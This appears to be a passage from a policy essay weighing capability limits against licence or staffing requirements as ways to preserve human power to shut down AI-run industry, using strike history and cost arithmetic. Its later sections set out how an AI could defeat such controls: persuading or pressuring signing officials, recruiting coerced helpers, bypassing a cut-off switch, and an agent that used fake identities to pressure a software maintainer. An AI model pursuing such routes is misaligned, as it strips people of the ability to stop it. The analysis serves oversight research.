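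A licence would cost even less to administer, but missed renewals could be expensive. If five officials each spent a day renewing the licence every 14 days, they would work a total of 130 days a year, a little more than half of one full-time job. A site this expensive loses about $2.3 million for each day it stands idle. If all five officials had to sign and each missed one deadline in a hundred, the site would stop by accident about 1.3 times a year. If each stop lasted a day, the annual loss would be nearly $3 million, about half the cost of the 40 staff. Letting any three officials sign would remove almost all of that loss, but it would also make the site harder to stop on purpose.

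A legal requirement to employ people raises a factory's costs by a larger percentage when its other costs are lower. If a robot-heavy factory spends $30 million a year on machines, premises and energy, and the law makes it keep 40 people at a total cost of $6 million a year, its costs rise by 20%. If cheaper robots then cut its other costs to $10 million, the same 40 people add 60%. At $3 million, they add 200%.

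The staffing requirement has not changed, but the factory's other costs have fallen. This is a version of Baumol's cost disease, named after William Baumol, who observed that live music becomes relatively expensive as other industries grow more productive, because a string quartet still needs four players. Unlike the quartet, the factory could replace its required workers if the law allowed it. Each time robots get cheaper, repeal would therefore save a larger share of the factory's costs. Lower wages could offset some of this if few other jobs remained.

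#### Staffing ratios

A rule that sets a ratio of people to robots can limit the number of robots as well as raise costs. The data centre has one member of staff for every five robots. At that ratio, a country with 80 million robots would need 16 million staff. If the number of robots then doubled every year, after three years the country would need 128 million people, about three-quarters of the present American labour force. Companies would soon run out of people to hire.

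Some legislators might want that limit, but they could set it more openly with a cap. If they only wanted to keep people necessary, they could require a fixed human input at each site, which would let the operator add robots without adding staff in proportion.

#### Pressure for repeal

According to the Eleventh Circuit, the agency proposed a two-person minimum for train crews in 2016 and withdrew it in 2019, saying that such a rule would impede rail innovation and automation. Another court overturned the withdrawal in 2021, partly because the agency had also used it to try to block state laws on crew size. The agency issued the present rule in 2024, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld it by two votes to one on 11 August 2026. The following month, industry groups asked the full court to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *Rail Industry Wants Full 11th Circ. To Review FRA Rule*).

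But industry pressure does not always succeed. The first Trump administration withdrew the proposed rule, but the second defended the final one in court, and BLET, the locomotive engineers' union, gave it "full credit" for doing so. The same administration has been less protective of another 2024 rail rule, on the certification of signal employees, which the Federal Railroad Administration (2026) proposed to rescind in May after receiving petitions against it.

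A union defends the crew rule because its members would lose jobs without it. A law that kept mechanics in data centres would have similar defenders, at least while there were enough mechanics to matter politically. A law that relied on a licence would cost operators much less, but fewer people would have a personal reason to defend it, since the officials who signed the licences would probably have other work to do.

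### Sixteen trillion dollars of permits

Plan A gives a rough idea of what a capability limit might cost. Its 80 million American robot permits, at around $200,000 each, would together be worth

80,000,000 × $200,000 = $16 trillion,

or about half of what the American economy now produces in a year. This is arithmetic on a scenario, so it is not a forecast.

The price of a permit reflects how much more a buyer expects to gain from one additional robot than the robot costs. This price is not the amount the country would lose, because when a company pays the government $200,000 for a permit, the government can spend that money. Rodriguez and Cox report that in Plan A the proceeds from trading computing permits fund a dividend for citizens.

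The country loses the net benefit of the robots that companies would have bought without the cap. Suppose they would have bought another 40 million, and that the net benefit of each additional robot falls steadily from $200,000 for the first to nothing for the last. The average is $100,000, so the loss is $4 trillion. The 40 million figure is invented, and if permits lasted only a year, a loss of this kind could recur every year. Still, the example shows why the permits' total value can greatly overstate the harm.

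The cap would apply to an economy already growing very fast. Rodriguez and Cox put growth at about 85% a year by 2032–33 with the limits in place. They also say that only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, so a cap can prevent an enormous number of machines from being built while preserving very little human work.

These growth figures may be far too high. The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls the economic projections overly optimistic but "not crazy", and thinks the plan could still work with much weaker growth. If companies wanted fewer than 80 million robots, permits would cost almost nothing and the cap would do little harm. One advantage of tradable permits over a flat ban on repair robots is that legislators can use the permit price to estimate how much companies value one more robot.

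Permits would also give their owners a reason to defend the cap. A company that had bought 10,000 of them would own $2 billion in permits that would become worthless if the government repealed the cap. It might therefore oppose repeal even if it wanted more robots.

### Blocked safety gains and foreign rivals

Capability limits can also keep out machines that would make work safer. A robot that can repair a high-voltage cabinet can spare an electrician from doing it. When the American rail agency withdrew its crew proposal in 2019, it argued that automation would reduce accidents caused by people. RAND expects the benefits of advanced robots to outweigh their risks in many settings, which is partly why it found so few "no regrets" restrictions.

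Dependency-based laws can have the same effect if they require people to do the dangerous work. A mechanic who is legally required to work next to a high-voltage cabinet can still be electrocuted. A licence avoids this problem because the official who signs it can work somewhere safe.

Critics also worry that limits at home will help rivals abroad. If one country's robot industry doubles every year while another's doubles every two years, the faster one grows eight times as much over six years. If a staffing rule made factories much more expensive, it could cause a similar gap, but a 0.7% increase like the data centre's probably would not.

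Railroads raised a domestic version of this concern, arguing that the crew rule would move freight onto trucks, which may be less safe. The Federal Railroad Administration replies in *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements (New Technology and Automated Operations)* that the final rule costs less than the railroads had projected and that it does not expect such a shift. That reply depends on the low cost estimate that the railroads dispute. For autonomous industry, the equivalent would be production moving to a country with weaker limits, where the first country's inspectors could not go.

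Plan A proposes that the United States and China accept limits together. Many critics doubt that either would agree. thezvi replies that these critics should work on an alternative, which is a fair challenge but gives little reason to expect an agreement. Without an agreement, a country that limited its own industry would have to weigh the danger it avoided at home against the risk of falling behind other countries.

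### When delay is the purpose

Supporters of capability limits can accept much of this criticism and still want the limits, because they want progress to slow down. They would see a five-year delay in building a robot as part of the benefit. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox explain that researchers probably need more than a few months to make such a system reliably do what people want, and that Plan A lets the pause continue indefinitely if the researchers fail.

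The argument depends on the danger being real and fairly close. Thezvi reports that Lee, who expects AI to need people for decades, found Plan A so implausible that he struggled to know where to start. Although thezvi disagrees with people who think superintelligence is far off, he says they should oppose the plan, since they would be giving up a lot to slow something that was already slow enough.

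Delay is also useful only if it slows the right developments. A ban on robots that repair robots would give people more time before industry could maintain itself without them, but it would do much less to slow AI research, which takes place mostly on computers. The software needed to run such robots could be ready long before the ban ended. After repeal, manufacturers would still have to build the robots, but they might not have to wait for the software to control them.

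## Which definition better preserves the power to shut down

The cost of either law buys little safety unless people could actually use the dependence it protects. The argument that they could has five premises:

1. People hold an input that the facility needs.
2. They can agree to withhold it.
3. The facility stops before anyone finds a substitute.
4. People can bear the stoppage.
5. Those in charge recognise the danger in time.

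If any of the five premises is false, people have no leverage they can use to shut the industry down. If each premise independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true would be about one third.

A capability-based definition mainly helps to keep the input under human control, because people must repair the robots if robots cannot. The model dependency clause also protects people who refuse and prohibits substitutes that could keep the site running. Neither makes a stoppage easier to bear or ensures that anyone notices a danger.

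Nobody has tested this argument on a dangerous AI-run facility. Strikes are the closest historical evidence, because strikers try to stop a system by withholding their work. But strikers usually want to return to work once their employer gives in, while people shutting down a dangerous facility want it to stay off.

### The air traffic controllers' strike

On 3 August 1981 about 11,400 of the 17,272 air traffic controllers in the United States walked out, according to *Air Traffic Control System*, an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). No machine could do their job, yet ABA Journal's *August 5, 1981* reports that air traffic was back to 75% of normal within two days. The NTSB found that capacity ranged from 75% to 83% of the airlines' pre-strike schedules.

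President Reagan fired the remaining strikers on 5 August. UTA Libraries' *The 1981 PATCO Strike* puts the replacements at about 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who had not joined the strike and 900 military controllers. Those 5,900 people were about a third of the usual workforce. The strikers complained that their replacements were working 60-hour weeks, but even that schedule would have supplied only about half the usual hours. Airlines made the job easier by cutting flights at busy times. After surveying 45 facilities, the NTSB concluded that the government had not compromised any basic procedures to keep planes flying.

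A ban on automated air traffic control would not have helped the striking controllers, because other people replaced them. The system needed controllers, but it could run without most of those it already had. A capability-based law on autonomous industry would have the same gap. It could keep every repair robot out of a data centre, but the operator could still bring in managers or contractors when the mechanics walked out.

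Under the model dependency clause, those managers and contractors would count as substitutes, and the employer could not fire people for refusing. But in 1981 the employer was the government. The controllers would have kept the power to stop air traffic only if Congress had forbidden the president to use military controllers, which few legislatures would want to do.

The controllers also gave their opponents time to prepare. ABA Journal notes that the airlines and aviation authorities had drawn up detailed plans for handling a strike long before it happened. According to UTA Libraries, the union thought the strike could work if every member took part, but not all of them did.

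### Telephone strikes after automatic switching

Telephone operators lost much of their leverage to machines. In 1919, when operators still connected calls by hand, their strike in Massachusetts brought business in New England to a standstill. The company agreed to the strikers' demands in less than a week, according to Mass Moments' *Telephone Operators Strike*. Telephones that let callers dial for themselves spread over the following years.

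In April 1968, 200,000 workers struck the Bell System, which served about 85 million subscribers. NZPA-Reuter's *Phone Strike Still On* reported that management and administrative staff took over the switchboards in the 40 affected states. Time's *Telephones* describes "only minor breakdowns" in the highly automated network. The union itself still used the network to coordinate the strike. Late one night its negotiator in New York dialled its president in Washington directly, and the president then called 19 other strike teams without delay.

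A larger strike against the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) in 1983 had a similar effect on the public. About 700,000 workers stayed out for 22 days. According to *The Line You Have Reached... Disconnect It!* (Cabins, 2010), a reposted 1983 article by a radical critic of both the company and the unions, 97% of basic phone service was automated and 250,000 managers were available as strikebreakers. In Texas about 10,000 managers kept the system going, and The Baytown Sun reported that the strike did not affect calls people dialled themselves.

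Some services did stop. *Mich. Bell operators put city on hold* (Czechowski and Tensa, 1983) reported that the company's Ann Arbor office would answer only urgent calls to the operator and connect no new phones. A union official in Dallas warned that the whole system might seriously deteriorate in a long strike. He may have been right, since the backlog of repairs kept growing, but the strike ended first. The network resembled the example data centre, which would run for 69 days without its mechanics before it had too few robots.

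The unions still won a 5.5% pay rise for the first year and avoided higher medical costs. *Labor History* (2025), from the American Postal Workers Union (APWU), counts the strike as a success. Cabins thinks the clerks had more leverage than the operators because AT&T needed their paperwork for its court-ordered break-up on 1 January 1984. *Resistance in the Digital Workplace*, a dissertation on telephone workers, similarly finds that automation limited the power of call-centre workers, but it describes a successful strike against Verizon in 2000.

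These successes are evidence of bargaining power, which is easier to keep than the power to shut machines down. An employer may give in to avoid lost sales or late paperwork even though its machines are still running. If the purpose is to stop an AI system from using a data centre, delaying the owner's paperwork does not help.

A capability limit on switching equipment would have kept telephone operators necessary, but it would also have required many more of them. When 155,000 AT&T workers struck in 1986, the company was handling about 33 million long-distance calls a day, and The Harvard Crimson reported that only about 10% of them needed one of its 36,000 union operators. At that rate, connecting every call by hand would have taken about 360,000 operators. A dependency-based rule could have allowed automatic switching but required, say, a licensed person to restart each exchange every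 day. That would have taken far fewer people, but the strikers would have had leverage only if managers could not get the same licence.

### Talking people out of refusing

An AI system might not need replacements if it could persuade people to keep working or signing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint first released in June 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In most of the experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on British policy, chatted with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

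AI moved the ratings 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. In another experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

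The AI's advantage seems to come largely from how much text it can produce. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters they had coached. Conversations with more factual claims persuaded people more, though people were largely unable to tell which claims were accurate. A licensing law could therefore reasonably require an AI system's case for renewal to reach officials as a short document, with time for someone to check it.

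The officials who renew the example data centre's licence would be obvious targets for persuasion by an AI. Among study participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI. If an AI had the same independent chance of persuading each of five officials who meant to refuse renewal, it would get all five signatures about 2.5% of the time and at least three 46% of the time.

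Officials would probably be harder to persuade than the participants, who were paid volunteers with little at stake. An official would have colleagues, a briefing and a reputation to protect. The AI's effect on attitudes also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up survey five to ten months later. But an AI system that needs a signature every 14 days can argue its case again each time, so the effect does not need to last long.

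A large workforce is not necessarily safer, because an AI system can hold thousands of conversations at once. During the 1981 air traffic controllers' strike, about a third of the usual number of controllers kept most flights running, so an AI that persuaded one striker in three to return to work might defeat a similar strike. However, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it is hard to get people to have a 14-minute conversation without paying them.

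AI systems may also use deception and pressure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes an agent in a cybersecurity test that used fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access and disabled some safety filters, and it cannot be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. Even so, the agent was trying to get a person's approval, which is what a licensing law relies on. AISI attributes the good outcome in several cases to human vigilance, since no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

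### A few coerced or willing helpers

In her exchange with Lee, Cotra says that once AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a small number of coerced people or willing defectors becomes a serious concern. The number of people AI needs matters mainly relative to the number who could do the work.

Suppose 1% of the people able to do some job would help an AI, for money, out of fear or because they believed in its cause. If the AI needs 10 million workers and 20 million people have the skills, it gets 200,000 helpers, 2% of what it needs. If it needs 1,000 workers and a million people have the skills, it gets 10,000, ten times as many as it needs.

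Recruitment is much easier if the work is unskilled. Cotra imagines AI systems that survive with the help of a thousand people who wear cameras and earpieces and do as they are told. Almost any adult could do this, so the systems would have to recruit only about one adult in five million. Lee agrees that an AI could in theory run a society this way, perhaps a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. But he thinks it would take tens of millions of people, and he hopes they would not tolerate it. He thinks an AI that needed only a thousand human bodies could instead use humanoid robots that broke down every week, and constantly repair or replace them.

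Limits on what robots can do help keep many people necessary, because every task that machines cannot do requires someone in the right place. They do less to ensure that the work requires skill. A ban on dexterous robots would not stop an AI from telling an untrained person which cable to unplug, and that person could replace a striking technician. A thorough capability-based law would therefore have to restrict AI that directs people as well as robots that do their work.

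A licence deliberately limits the power to sign to a few people. If five named officials must all sign, four willing officials are not enough, and nobody else can sign in place of the fifth. But an AI or its human allies could threaten five officials much more easily than ten million workers. They could also avoid needing the signatures by coercing one electrician to bypass the cut-off.

People can even remain indispensable after they have lost control. Cotra concedes in Planned Obsolescence that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep robust control while still depending on people for important physical tasks. Slave owners likewise depended on the people they enslaved, who risked violence or death if they refused to work. If AI systems had such control, an inspector who checked only whether factories would stop without people would find that they all complied with a dependency-based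 law. But people would not be free to refuse to work, and the authorities who were supposed to protect that freedom might no longer be able to.

### Whether an AI would gamble on its supply chain

AI Impacts gives a more hopeful reason to think dependence protects people. An AI with long-term goals would risk its own future if it killed everyone before testing whether it could do their work (see the discussion of chip factories). AI Impacts accepts that such an AI might instead enslave or persuade the people with the necessary skills until it had learned them. But it would need all the relevant people to cooperate, and they are spread around the world and probably do not share an ideology. AI Impacts thinks getting their cooperation would be significantly harder than persuading a small group the AI had picked.

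Good robot hands would reduce the AI's risk but not remove it. Most people have hands capable of doing a chip technician's job, but they would still need to learn how.

This reasoning does not cover an AI without long-term goals, which might not care whether it survived. AI Impacts replies that such an AI would also have less reason to seize resources or kill everyone, but notes that people sometimes commit murder-suicide. A reader objects that the post overstates the difficulties because it never tries to solve the problem from the AI's point of view, and so misses obvious partial solutions. For example, an AI could stockpile chips before it acted, or spare the workers it needed.

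AI Impacts' argument and Cotra's concession are both compatible with an AI sparing those workers. An AI that needs chip technicians has a reason to keep them alive and working, but they may still be unable to stop it. AI Impacts' argument is therefore stronger evidence that dependence would delay human extinction than that it would preserve the power to shut the AI down.

It also applies much better to physical dependencies than to licences. An AI cannot easily rehearse running an entire supply chain in secret. A cut-off switch is a single obstacle, which an AI might practise bypassing on an identical switch elsewhere. Capability limits that leave people doing necessary work at many stages would therefore deter an AI more than a licence would. A dependency-based law could have the same effect if it required human work at each of those stages, but staffing would then cost much more.

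### Bearing the stoppage

A strike works partly because of the harm it causes. New England's telephone company gave in quickly in 1919 because business could not go on without operators. When officials consider shutting down an AI system, the same kind of harm discourages them. If cutting its power closes hospitals and banks, they have to answer to the patients and depositors, while a system whose goals don't involve hospitals or banks loses nothing from the closures.

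The 1981 air traffic controllers' strike suggests that the public can lose patience quickly even when most of a service keeps running. At least three-quarters of scheduled flights continued, but UTA Libraries cites a writer who compared the inconvenience to a fuel shortage or a natural disaster and said the public blamed the controllers' union.

Officials can use a licence to stop one site and leave the others running. Stopping the example data centre would cost about $2.3 million a day, and closing a thousand similar sites would cost $2.3 billion a day, not counting customers' losses in either case. A general refusal by power workers or miners is harder to target and would harm many people who had nothing to do with the danger. But stopping one data centre might not stop an AI that could copy itself to another, so officials would sometimes have to accept the larger cost.

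Waiting can also be harder on the people who refuse than on the operator. If the data centre's mechanics walked out without legal protection, each would lose about $28,000 in pay before the robots fell behind on day 69, while the operator would have lost almost no output. According to Cabins, the largest telephone union's strike fund was too small for a long strike in 1983. The model dependency clause avoids this problem by guaranteeing the pay of people who refuse, though someone would have to make sure they received it.

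### Recognising the danger in time

People have to notice a danger, agree to act and then wait for the facility to stop, all before the harm becomes irreversible. If noticing takes *D* days, agreeing takes *C*, stopping takes *T*, and the harm becomes irreversible after *H*, a shutdown works only if

*D* + *C* + *T* < *H*.

Suppose an AI seizes the example data centre and would cause irreversible harm after 60 days. A 14-day licence leaves officials at least 46 days to notice and agree. The mechanics' refusal would take 69 days to work, so it would be too late even if they walked out on the first day. If the AI needed 180 days, the mechanics would have 111 days to notice and organise.

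A capability-based rule could help officials notice sooner that an industry is becoming able to run without people. Under a ban on robots that repair robots, one illegal repair gives officials a reason to investigate. Under a law that relies only on a licence, robots may repair one another every day, so a repair is not a warning sign. People would also be more likely to notice an AI practising the skills it would need to operate without them if that practice were illegal or at least reportable. A licensing law could gain this advantage by requiring operators to report when robots first take over a necessary human task.

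Renewals give officials a regular occasion to check for danger, though officials may approve them without checking. Renewals also let officials act with little warning, because a single official who can block one doesn't have to tell anyone until the deadline. A union has to discuss a strike with thousands of members, and an AI that follows the discussion can stockpile parts or recruit helpers, much as the aviation authorities prepared for the air traffic controllers' strike.

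### Whose power it is

A capability-based law does not assign shutdown leverage to any particular group. Workers who still do what machines cannot have some leverage if they are organised and legally free to refuse work. However, their employer can try to replace them, and their government may order them back to work. In 2024, for example, President Biden could have asked a court to order dockworkers back.

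Workers may also use their leverage for their own purposes. In 1983 the telephone unions bargained over pay, medical costs and job security. Cabins complains that they could instead have demanded that AT&T pay to modernise local networks, which would have spared customers higher bills and put the public on the strikers' side. Mechanics might well shut down a site that threatened their own town, but the public has less reason to expect them to give up their jobs over a danger that officials have told them is remote.

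A licence lets the government, or whichever officials sign it, shut a site down. This works well against a company that ignores the law, but poorly against a government that uses autonomous industry to build weapons or suppress protests. Its officials would keep approving its own sites and could refuse to approve its opponents'. Workers might then be the only people able to stop the machines, but the same government would have strong reasons to make those workers replaceable.

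Owners can already turn off their own sites, so a law that requires other people's approval adds little if those people work for the owner. Germany's technical supervisors for autonomous vehicles are in roughly this position, since the vehicle's keeper chooses them. AI companies may also gain influence through their models. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that whoever controls the most persuasive models could tilt public arguments by deciding which positions those models will argue for. A company that owned both the models and the data centres could use the models to argue against closing the data centres.

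The public would have leverage mostly through elections, which are too slow for an emergency. Legislators could spread the power by dividing the five signatures among, for example, a regulator, a judge, an opposition legislator, the local council and a representative of the site's workers. If all five had to sign, each could stop the site, but each could also refuse to sign until they got something unrelated, such as higher wages. If any four signatures were enough, stopping the site would take two refusals. If each signatory accidentally missed one deadline in a hundred, the site would then stop by mistake about once every 40 years. An AI with a 48% chance of changing each person's mind would get four signatures about 16% of the time, even if all five people had meant to refuse.
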